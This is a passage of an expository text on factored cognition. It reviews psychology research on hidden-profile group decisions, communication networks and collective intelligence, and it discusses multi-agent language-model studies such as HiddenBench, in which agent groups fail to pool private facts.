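Psychologists have also run experiments that divide the information among a group's members, so that together they know enough to choose well but no single member does. These experiments are closer to factored work than those that give everyone the whole problem, although the members still know the goal and can talk freely.

### How a hidden profile works

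A hidden profile is a group decision task whose right answer appears only when members pool facts they hold separately. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates it with three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
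| Dina | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Emil | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Farah | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A |

If they voted straight away, all three would choose B. But each could learn four new facts favouring A from the other two, and none favouring B.

Stasser and Titus gave such a task to students, who met in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 facts, of which eight were positive for the best candidate and four for each of the others. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In other groups, each student read only two of the best candidate's eight positive facts but all four of his negative ones. The researchers warned everyone that other members might know things they did not, and collected the profiles before the discussion, so the students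 had to rely on memory.

When everyone had all the facts, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose the best candidate, compared with 18 per cent of 38 groups when the facts were divided. Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions in either of the two versions with divided facts. The share of students who preferred the best candidate fell from 25 to 20 per cent in one and from 21 to 17 per cent in the other.

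Which candidate counted as "best" depended on how other students had rated the facts, so a group could reasonably disagree. But groups that had all the information judged the same candidates and mostly agreed with the ratings.

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a meta-analysis. Groups mentioned about two standard deviations more shared facts than private ones, a very large difference. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they were also eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. If "eight times" refers to odds, as is usual in meta-analyses, and 80 per cent of fully informed groups succeed (odds of 4 to 1), then about 33 per cent of hidden-profile groups would succeed (odds of 1 to 2).

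The problem also affects professionals. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on group decisions in children's heart medicine, cites a study in which clinical teams made more wrong diagnoses when the relevant facts were divided among their members.

### Why private facts stay private

One explanation needs no bias in anyone's mind. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and n people know it, Stasser's sampling formula gives the chance that the group hears it:

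P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This has the same form as the chance that a group contains at least one solver. With p = 0.3, a group of three has a 66 per cent chance of hearing a shared fact and a 30 per cent chance of hearing a private one. In the example above, the discussion would include an average of 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, although the group knows nearly twice as many facts for A. On average, more facts for A than for B would come up only if members mentioned more than about 38 per cent of what they know.

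An assumption of 0.3 is realistic for private facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three used an online chat to choose a job candidate. Without help, the groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, or 28 per cent.

But sampling alone does not explain why groups choose B. Dina starts with three facts for A and would hear, on average, 1.2 of the other four, so she would end up knowing 4.2 facts for A and 4 for B. If she counted everything she knew, including facts no one had mentioned, discussion should move her towards A, but it did not move people that way in the experiment by Stasser and Titus.

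One reason may be that people give more weight to what they hear repeatedly. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that they fail to correct for repetition, so a fact three people mention feels like more evidence than a fact one person mentions. But Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that only the amount of private information the groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions. In these groups, at least, discussing shared facts did little harm in itself.

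### Early preferences

Groups also often settle on whatever most members already prefer. Of the 56 groups that Stasser and Titus observed, 52 chose the candidate with the most support before the discussion, or one of two tied for the most. Seven groups chose the best candidate even though the facts were divided among their members, and all seven included at least two members who favoured him from the start. When people open a meeting by stating their preferences and find that they agree, they have little reason to go through the evidence.

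A group can still choose wrongly after its members have shared every fact. In 2003 Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt tested people individually, letting them form a preference from part of the information before giving them the rest. Many kept their first choice because they judged facts that supported it to be more important than facts that contradicted it. Later experiments suggest that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason alone, even if they exchanged all their information and coordinated perfectly.

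*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore treats discussing information and processing it as separate problems. A group can do too little of either, or do either one-sidedly. A longer meeting might bring out more facts, but people who have already made up their minds may still dismiss them.

### What helps

Several remedies have had some success. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, recommends asking members to recall relevant facts before they meet and telling them who is expert in what. In Stasser and colleagues' murder-mystery experiments, groups mentioned more private clues if everyone knew which member was the expert on which suspect. Telling the experts privately was not enough. Groups that believed the clues could prove who was guilty had a reason to keep looking for missing ones,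 and they were more likely to name the right suspect than groups that thought they had to judge who was the most likely.

The evidence on whether disagreement helps groups is mixed. Stasser and Titus gave the members of some groups facts that would split them between the two weaker candidates, hoping this would lead to a fuller discussion, but it did not help. But in 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed at the start solved more hidden profiles, even if nobody started with the right answer.

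An organiser can also assign someone to disagree. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The paper adds that the benefit may be smaller when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a related advocacy procedure. Their groups discussed more private facts but also more shared ones.

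Córdova and colleagues combined several remedies in an AI facilitator, which summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to agree too quickly. It had no information about the candidates beyond what people wrote. Among 138 groups, 57 per cent of those with a facilitator chose the best candidate, compared with 33 per cent of those without. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

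Better pooling may account for only part of this gain. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the facilitator also made unanimous votes more common. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, up from 1.7. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, not a statistically significant increase, but improved just as much. Members of these groups may have needed help reaching agreement more than they needed extra facts.

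### The same test for language models

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a 65-task test for AI systems. They designed three tasks by hand, adapted five from experiments with people and had the language model GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if individual agents usually solved it with all the facts and rarely solved it with only their own share.

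In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. The facts they share make West City and East Town look better than North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

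Water from the dam will flood the bridge, and the truck will block the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. None of the four facts proves much alone, and an agent could easily think its own fact was not worth mentioning.

Li and colleagues tested 15 language models. Groups whose members each held only some of the facts averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. The best groups, made up of copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67 per cent. Larger models and models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

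People did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on the three hand-designed tasks, the only ones on which Li and colleagues tested both:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and a third for GPT-4.1. Three tasks are too few for a general comparison, but *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found a similar difference on the Wason card task. When only one member of a human group had picked a card, the group almost always considered that card early. Groups of models often agreed on an answer before any model had mentioned the card.

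To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues forced each one to state all its information in the first round. They also tried a lighter procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and remaining doubts, and voted. The results on 18 tasks were:

| Model | Ordinary discussion | Structured procedure | Forced to state everything |
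|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |

The models could evidently combine the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share everything was less effective, raising GPT-4.1's score on the three hand-designed tasks to 47 per cent. Adding one dissenting agent was no more dependable a remedy for models than it is for people. On the same tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent but reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent.

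### Newer models and harder versions

More recent models still have the problem. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, found that groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents that took turns to speak were right on 43 per cent of HiddenBench tasks, but the model scored 95 per cent when it had every fact. Babu and colleagues then added a controller that decides after each message whether to ask for new evidence, challenge the leading answer, have someone explain a disagreement or call on an agent that has said little. With a controller that followed simple rules, the groups scored 100 per cent. Across 12 models, the average score rose from 26 to 83 per cent.

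Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer an explanation of when a correct minority can win. Let c be how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and let a be how often it then adopts that answer privately too. Let γ be the net rate at which agents correct themselves after seeing others disagree. A small correct minority grows only if c stays below

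c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.55, so the minority can grow as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55 per cent of the time. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 0.40.

In tests of nine models, those that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often but adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it, much as the students had. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. Switching off the reasoning step made discussion more useful.

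But a high score on HiddenBench may not carry over to real decisions, because its private facts always point to the right answer. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found that one small model was right 91 per cent of the time when it had only the private facts, but about 70 per cent when it had all the facts. They then wrote tasks in which the private facts could be helpful, misleading or irrelevant. On these tasks, keeping the facts that the fewest agents knew was no better than keeping facts at random.

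The same caution applies to the experiments with people. A group can choose well without pooling anything if its private facts favor the same option as its shared ones, and nobody knows how often real committees face a hidden profile.

Imel and colleagues also found that the models, like people, were biased towards repeated facts. Each fact had a label showing which agents held it, and the models gave more weight to facts that many agents held, even though those facts were widely held only because the researchers had given them to everyone. In the classic arrangement, removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

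### Knowing what to ask

These failures count against open discussion as a way of combining partial knowledge. In a factored system, by contrast, the organiser asks workers specific questions, so they don't have to think of mentioning a fact themselves. A worker who only has to report the height of a river also has no preferred destination to defend.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) shows how well pooling can work when the organiser knows where the evidence is. The task had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, each of which restricted the answer, for example by ruling out two options. Workers copied their cards into a common table, a program checked the entries, and a final agent chose the answer. The system was right 26 per cent of the time when the table contained an average of 36 per cent of the decisive clues, 96 per cent of the time when it contained 76 per cent,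 and every time when it contained them all. With all the clues, the small model Han used beat one almost nine times its size that worked without the table, since, as Han points out, a stronger model cannot work out restrictions that never reach it.

Copying a clue card is a self-contained subtask, and Han knew there were 16 cards to hand out. The emergency task is harder to divide. If an organiser asks, "Can people cross the bridge to West City?", the worker who knows that the river is just below the bridge will say yes. The organiser needs to ask whether anything is about to raise the river, but may not think of that without having heard of the dam. Asking workers what could change their answers would help, but that worker does not know about the dam either.

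The organiser could avoid the problem by asking every worker for everything they know, as Li and colleagues did when they forced agents to state all their facts. Four short facts would probably fit within the 650 characters that judges could read in Ought's experiments, but the contents of a hundred long documents would not. Someone would then have to decide which facts to pass on before anyone knew which ones mattered. The person combining the answers can also form an early preference and may then ask only questions likely to support it.

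## Experiments on who may communicate with whom

In most hidden-profile experiments, any member may speak to any other, yet groups still often fail to pool what they know. In a tree like Ought's, messages pass only up and down the branches. Since the late 1940s, psychologists have run experiments in which they decide who may send messages to whom, which Hutchins could not do on the ship's bridge.

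### Five people at a partitioned table

Alex Bavelas started this work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Harold Leavitt ran the best-known experiment for his doctoral thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), which he published as an article in 1951. He seated five students around a table with partitions between them. They could pass written notes through slots, and he could block any slot.

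Each student had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and everyone had to find the one symbol that was on all five cards. Each card lacked a different symbol, so the quickest method was for each student to report the symbol missing from their card. The symbol that nobody reported was the answer.

Leavitt compared four networks, with five groups in each, and every group solved 15 of these problems. In the wheel, four people could write only to a fifth in the centre. In the chain, the five were in a line. The Y was a chain with a fork at one end. In the circle, everyone could write to two neighbours.

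| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution, in seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages for a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors over 15 problems (median) | 14 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job, out of 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

In any network of n people, it takes at least n − 1 messages to bring all the information to one person and another n − 1 to send out the answer. The minimum is therefore 2(n − 1), or eight for a group of five, and every wheel group achieved this minimum at least once.

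The circle groups could have been faster. By sending 14 messages in the right order, they could have finished in three steps, the fewest possible for five people in any network. But they never settled on a system, and 17 of the 25 members said afterwards that their group needed better planning. Members of the wheel had to send everything to the centre, so their groups were usually well organised by the fourth or fifth problem.

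Wheel groups depended heavily on the person in the centre. In one group, the student in that position mistook the others' reports for answers and passed them on as such. That group made 34 of the 49 errors in the five wheel groups. Circle groups made more errors than the others but corrected 61 per cent of them, compared with 37 per cent in the chain. A circle member hears from two people and can notice when their messages conflict, while the people at the ends of a chain hear from only one.

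### When the centre has too much to do

Finding a common symbol takes little thought. In 1964 the psychologist Marvin Shaw reviewed experiments that also used harder problems, such as arithmetic. He concluded that centralised networks were usually faster on simple tasks and decentralised ones on complex tasks. He argued that this was because a complex task overloads the person in the centre, who has to read everyone's messages, answer their questions and work out the solution.

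*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) cites a 1960 study by Mauk Mulder that complicates this conclusion. In that study, centralised groups did better even on difficult problems once they had developed a centralised way of making decisions. The overload may therefore be partly a problem of getting started. A group that meets for an hour may never get past it, and a tree of workers who each have 15 minutes would have even less time.

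### Why a well-connected group can settle too early

In Leavitt's task, the students already had all the information they needed between them. Many problems require people to search for solutions that nobody has yet. Researchers call the search for new solutions "exploration" and call using or copying known ones "exploitation". A group needs both, because it will discover nothing if its members only copy, and a discovery is of little use unless people adopt it.

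Copying is risky when the parts of a solution depend on each other. Suppose a baker makes decent bread at a low temperature with a long baking time. Raising the temperature alone burns the loaf, and shortening the time alone leaves it raw. Doing both might make better bread, but the baker will not discover this by changing one thing at a time. The original recipe is called a local optimum because every small change to it makes the bread worse.

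In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching for solutions to problems with many local optima. In each round, an agent looked at its neighbours' solutions and copied the best one if it was better than its own. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own solution and kept it if it helped. When every agent could see every other, they all soon copied the same fairly good solution and got stuck on it. When agents could see only their immediate neighbours, good solutions spread slowly. In a ring of 100 agents, a solution needed 50 rounds to reach the far side, so the agents there had time to improve different solutions, one of which might turn out better. Well-connected groups were ahead at first, but poorly connected groups did better in the long run.

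The effect depends on whether parts of the solution affect one another. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated a similar search, including a version in which the parts were independent, like the dials on Simon's clicking safe. In that version, all the groups eventually found the best solution, and those that copied the best member found it fastest.

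### Tests with people

Researchers have since tested Lazer and Friedman's prediction on people. Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone ran an early experiment in 2008. Mason and Watts published another in 2012 (*Collaborative learning in networks*), as did Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in 2016, and Brackbill and Centola in 2020 (*Impact of network structure on collective learning*).

| Experiment | Task | Which networks did better |
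|---|---|---|
| Mason, Jones and Goldstone | Guess numbers, seeing neighbours' guesses and scores | Long-range links when little exploration was needed, local cliques when broad exploration was |
| Mason and Watts | Search a map for oil, seeing three neighbours' results | Those with short routes between people |
| Derex and Boyd | Build up innovations, learning from other members | Partly connected groups, which found complex solutions that fully connected ones never did |
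| Brackbill and Centola | Improve statistical models in 16 data science competitions | Those that spread information slowly, in every trial |

Mason and Watts's result differs from the others. They ran 256 games, each with 16 people and 15 rounds. Everyone had three neighbours, and only the arrangement of the links varied. The average number of steps between two people ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 across the eight networks (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026, *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*). Groups with shorter routes earned more, even on complex maps. They also explored more, although the simulation had led people to expect them to explore less.

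One possible reason is the arrangement of payoffs, called the landscape. Mason and Watts's map had one main peak, and nearby points usually had similar payoffs, so anyone who heard about a good spot knew roughly where to look. Players could also drill anywhere on the map, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents could only make small changes or copy one another.

But Barkoczi and Galesic show that the landscape cannot be the whole explanation. They simulated groups of 100 agents who copied a solution only if it beat their own. Agents using the best-member rule considered the highest-scoring solution they saw, and those using the conformity rule considered the most common one. Poorly connected networks did better under the best-member rule, and well-connected ones did better under the conformity rule. The same reversal occurred on Mason and Watts's type of landscape.

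Suppose an agent's own solution is worth 45 points, one neighbour has a solution worth 60, and two others share one worth 50. Under the best-member rule, the agent copies the solution worth 60, so a single good solution can spread quickly through a well-connected group. Under the conformity rule, it copies the solution worth 50 because more neighbours have it. Good solutions then spread more slowly, which leaves time for exploration. Short routes between agents help in this case because the group is no longer in danger of copying too fast.

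Mason and Watts's players were disproportionately likely to copy a location that two or three of their neighbours had chosen, which resembles the conformity rule. In Brackbill and Centola's competitions, people could copy only better solutions, and they explored in small steps. The two studies' opposite results therefore fit the theory. The competitions are weaker evidence about how people search when they can choose their own method, because the software made participants search much as the simulated agents did.

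Barkoczi and Galesic also found that on complex problems, agents who looked at three others did better in the long run than those who looked at nine, whichever rule they used. Limiting what each member sees can therefore improve a group's search, provided good solutions still spread.

### Searching for facts and searching for answers

So far, "exploration" has meant trying different solutions, which Shore and colleagues separated from searching for information. They asked groups of 16 to work out who would carry out a terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. Each person could search a database of 69 to 83 clues once a minute for 25 minutes. They could also send clues to their neighbours and see their neighbours' current answers.

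The main difference between the networks was clustering, the extent to which a person's contacts are also in contact with each other. In one highly clustered network, the 16 people formed four tight groups of four, with a few links between the groups. A second had some of these links rewired to create shortcuts. A third was a ring with no clustering, and a fourth had clusters arranged in a hierarchy.

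Clustering helped people avoid looking for the same facts. In Shore and colleagues' estimates for a group's first problem, the tight clusters found each clue an average of 4.0 times and the ring 4.8 times. But people in clusters also converged on the same explanations. The tight clusters proposed about 35 different answers, and the ring and the rewired network 41 each. Among people who copied answers, those in more clustered positions were more likely to copy wrong ones, although this correlation may have other causes.

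Overall, the tight clusters did best. The ring earned about 17 per cent less and the rewired network about 9 per cent less. This result depends on the task, since missing clues were a major obstacle here. If everyone has the facts and the difficulty is interpreting them, clustering could do more harm than good.

Shore and colleagues suggest that people should share raw information widely while gathering it but keep their theories to themselves. This would also help with hidden profiles.

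### Taking breaks from each other

Another way to protect independent thinking is to limit when people communicate. In 2018 Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people could always see the others' solutions, some could see them only at intervals, and some never could.

Groups whose members never saw each other's work often included someone who found the best route, but their average result was poor. Constant contact raised the average but made anyone less likely to find the best route. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as groups with no contact, and their average was about as good as that of groups with constant contact. Solutions improved most when people saw each other's work after a period apart.

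A simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), by Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, supports a similar division of time. Agents first worked together on new solutions and later copied the best one. Collaboration increased exploration, and copying then brought everyone up to the level of the best member. When agents collaborated for at least one round before copying, fully connected groups did better than groups arranged in a line.

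### A hub when the evidence changes

A tree determines both when workers communicate and through whom. The closest test of one of its joins is Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*. They gave groups of nine a 15-minute murder mystery. Early clues pointed to an innocent suspect. After five minutes people could find evidence against the real culprit, and after ten minutes everyone received a clue that ruled out the first suspect.

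The experimenters compared several networks, with 30 groups in each. In the nine-person hub-and-spoke network, an average of 4.7 members had the right answer at the end. The average was 3.5 when everyone could communicate with everyone, and 3.2 for sets of nine people who had received nothing from others.

Fully connected groups tended to do either very well or very badly, and in half of them no more than one person was right. In the hub-and-spoke network, people on the edge could not pressure each other into agreement, so some noticed the new evidence and changed their minds. The person in the centre saw their answers and could pass on the correct one. The clearest advantage of the hub-and-spoke network was that fewer of its groups did very badly. The difference between the two networks' average results could more easily be due to chance.

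The benefit disappeared when a central group could influence the edge but received little from it. On average, only 3.1 members were then right. So the centre has to learn from the people around it as well as instruct them.

All these people were solving the same mystery, whereas Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, modelled teams in which each member works on a different but related part. This is closer to factored work, and decentralised teams did better at it. Adding links between members had modest effects, helping when they were refining their work and hurting when they were exploring new ideas.

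### What this suggests about a tree of workers

None of these experiments tested a deep tree, so applying their results to factored cognition is an inference. The closest small example is Leavitt's five-person chain, although all five people knew the whole task. The person at each end usually sent information through a neighbor to the person in the middle, so the chain worked as a tree with two levels below the top and one worker per level on each branch.

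A tree should protect independent search, because workers on separate branches cannot copy each other's early answers. But identical workers may still explore the same solutions if they start in the same place. He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's game with copies of one language model. By default the copies tended to start in the centre of the map, and shorter communication routes gave them no significant advantage. Adding one sentence that told them to choose their first point at random raised their payoff by more than three times the payoff difference between the networks.

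Independence also helps only if someone compares the results. The person in the middle of the murder-mystery network could see several answers to the same question. In a tree, assistants usually get different questions, so the person above them can compare answers only by giving the same question to more than one assistant, which repeats some of the work.

A tree needs few channels, but it concentrates communication where branches join. A worker in Ought's thought experiment who uses all 100 assistants has nine seconds per assistant to write the question, read the answer and fit it into the whole. If the worker instead used ten assistants who each managed ten others, they would have 90 seconds for each direct assistant, but every answer from the bottom would have to pass through another person's summary.

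A mistake at a join can also affect everyone below it. If one of the 100 people in the middle layer of Ought's tree misunderstands a question, that person's 100 assistants may do careful work on the wrong problem. Someone on a ship's bridge might overhear such a mistake and object, but workers on other branches of a tree never see it, and the person above sees only the final answer. An organiser could let workers on different branches share facts while keeping their conclusions private, as Shore and colleagues suggest for people. But each worker would then have more to read, and would need to know enough about the other branches to recognise which facts mattered.

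## Tests of a general intelligence in groups

The network experiments gave groups different communication channels and usually compared them on a single problem. Psychometric studies instead give many groups the same varied set of tasks. If the groups that do well on one task also do well on the rest, groups may have a general ability, as people seem to. Researchers can then ask whether that ability comes from able members or from a good way of working together, which factored cognition depends on.

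### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others. Psychologists measure such links with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so if the correlation is 0.5, that share is 25 per cent.

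Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain a whole table of correlations. The first factor is a weighted average of the task scores, with weights that make it capture as much as possible of the differences between groups. The second does the same with what is left over. If there are k tasks and every pair has a correlation of r, the first factor's share of all the variation is

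(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five unrelated tasks, the first factor accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in scores, because one factor can always account for one task. If the correlations between tasks are all 0.28, the share rises to 42 per cent. In intelligence tests for individuals, it is usually 30 to 50 per cent, and psychologists call the first factor general intelligence, or g.

A general factor summarises correlations but does not explain them. Some groups might do well on everything because their members are clever, because they try harder or because they organise themselves better. The factor also only ranks groups against each other, so a group could score highly and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

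### The first experiments

Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, applied this method to 699 people. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation and the second for 18 per cent. In a second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44 and 20 per cent. The researchers called the first factor collective intelligence, or c.

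They then looked for characteristics of the groups that went with a high score:

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the cleverest member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Average social perceptiveness | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

In the test of social perceptiveness, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person pictured is thinking or feeling. Women did better on it than men, which seemed to explain most of the link between a group's score and its share of women. The figure for speaking turns comes from a subset of groups whose members wore badges that recorded their conversation. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores.

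These correlations are modest. Social perceptiveness accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in c, and average intelligence for about 2 per cent. But c also predicted how well groups did on a harder task at the end of each study. In the first study, c correlated at 0.52 with how well groups played draughts against a computer. In the second, groups designed a building under strict rules. Intelligence predicted how well 63 people did this task alone, but group members' average intelligence did not significantly predict how well the group did.

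The factor also appears in groups that communicate only online. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, randomly assigned 68 groups of four either to sit around a table or to communicate only by text chat without knowing who the other members were. The first factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variation at the table and 41 per cent online. The eyes test predicted a group's score about equally well in both conditions, although members of the online groups could not see each other. In both conditions, groups that communicated more scored higher.

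That removes one objection to applying the research to factored cognition, where workers would communicate in writing. But people in the chat groups could still ask each other questions at any time and watch each other's work on a shared screen.

### Process against skill

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports the original result. It pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and 5,279 people, and found strong support for a general factor. How groups collaborated predicted this factor better than their members' skill did. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) puts the ratio at about two to one.

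Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* describes three parts of group process: how much effort members put in, what strategy they follow, and how well they use each member's knowledge and skill. Strategy includes deciding which tasks to divide up and which to do together.

One reason to be careful with the two-to-one figure is that part of the link between process and score may be built into the measurements. The researchers measure process using software records of what members do during the test. If all the members of a group work hard at copying out a text, the records will show more effort, and the group will also copy more text.

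Random assignment also reduces the differences in average skill between groups. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of randomly formed groups of three have a standard deviation of only about 9. When groups differ so little in skill, it is less able to predict how well they perform. An employer choosing between three experts and three beginners faces a much larger difference in skill, as does an organiser choosing between a strong AI model and a weak one.

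### How general is the factor?

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the factor explains little of the variation in many of the tasks. Woolley and colleagues' first study shows what they mean. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, list how strongly each task was related to the factor, and squaring those figures gives:

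| Task | Variation the factor accounts for |
|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 53% |
| Typing | 48% |
| Shopping trip | 32% |
| Moral judgements | 13% |
| Brainstorming | 10% |

The average is 31 per cent, lower than the original 43 per cent because it leaves out variation that belongs to only one task. A group's general score would be a fairly good guide to how well it solves visual puzzles but a very poor guide to how well it brainstorms. Rowe and colleagues add that a test of individual intelligence with a well-fitting general factor also averaged about 30 per cent, so the low figure is not unique to groups.

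Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups had not tried. Suppose that five tasks have nothing in common, but one group in ten makes so little effort that it scores two standard deviations lower on all of them. The correlation between any two tasks would then be about 0.26, almost the same as Woolley and colleagues found. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that the data do not support this explanation. Crede and Howardson also treat low effort as a statistical artefact, whereas Woolley counts effort among the processes that make a group collectively intelligent.

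In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people. They too found a large first factor, but the members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. The choice of tasks may explain some of the contrast with Woolley and colleagues. Bates and Gupta used tasks that resemble ordinary intelligence tests, whereas the earlier tasks included typing into a shared document without getting in each other's way, which depends less on the reasoning those tests measure.

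### Replications by other teams

Rowe and colleagues collected the research up to 2019 and found 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Woolley's team and its associates had reproduced the factor every time they tried, but all attempts by independent researchers, who contributed seven of the samples, had partly or completely failed.

That pattern is a warning, but the failures were of different kinds. Bates and Gupta reproduced the factor and explained it by individual intelligence. The independent study that Barlow summarises in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* rejected the factor altogether. Its first factor accounted for 42 per cent of the variation, similar to the original result, but with only three tasks the share would have been 33 per cent even if the tasks had been unrelated. Across all the studies with suitable data, 95 per cent of the correlations between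 tasks were positive, so there is better evidence that groups perform somewhat consistently across tasks than there is about why they do.

Rowe and colleagues also pooled eight samples in which groups later did a separate task. The average correlation between c and performance on that task was 0.26, about half the figure for draughts in the first study, and results varied widely. All but one of these samples came from Woolley's team. In the five samples that measured members' average intelligence, it correlated at only 0.06 with performance on the later task. But three earlier reviews of group performance had put that correlation at 0.28 on average, so c may predict performance no better than an ordinary intelligence test.

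Most of these studies were too small to settle the question. With 40 groups, a researcher has only a 37 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.26.

The same problem affects a later study by Rowe's team. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups. None of the three social predictors had a statistically significant correlation with the group's total score:

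| Predictor | Woolley and colleagues (2010) | Rowe and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Social perceptiveness | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Share of women | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 | 0.19 |

The two studies found nearly the same correlation for social perceptiveness, but the second study was too small for it to be statistically significant. The other two correlations changed direction between the studies, which is a more serious problem. Advice to make a group more intelligent by letting everyone speak equally often, or by adding women, goes well beyond this evidence.

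The 2024 study also found that two factors fitted the scores better than one. The first covered vocabulary, and the second covered puzzles, memory and brainstorming. Even the two-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, and 29 groups are too few to choose confidently between models. The group score did not predict performance on a task about surviving on the Moon. Among the 30 students who supplied marks for group assignments at university, the group score correlated with those marks at 0.47, and individual intelligence correlated with them at 0.40.

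Rowe and colleagues, who are not part of Woolley's team, criticised the research on c in papers published in 2021 and 2024. In the 2024 paper, they also point out that Riedl and colleagues' pooled analysis included only studies by Riedl's own team, about half of them published. Including many groups makes an estimate more precise but cannot correct for anything peculiar to one team's tasks or methods.

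### Memory, attention and reasoning

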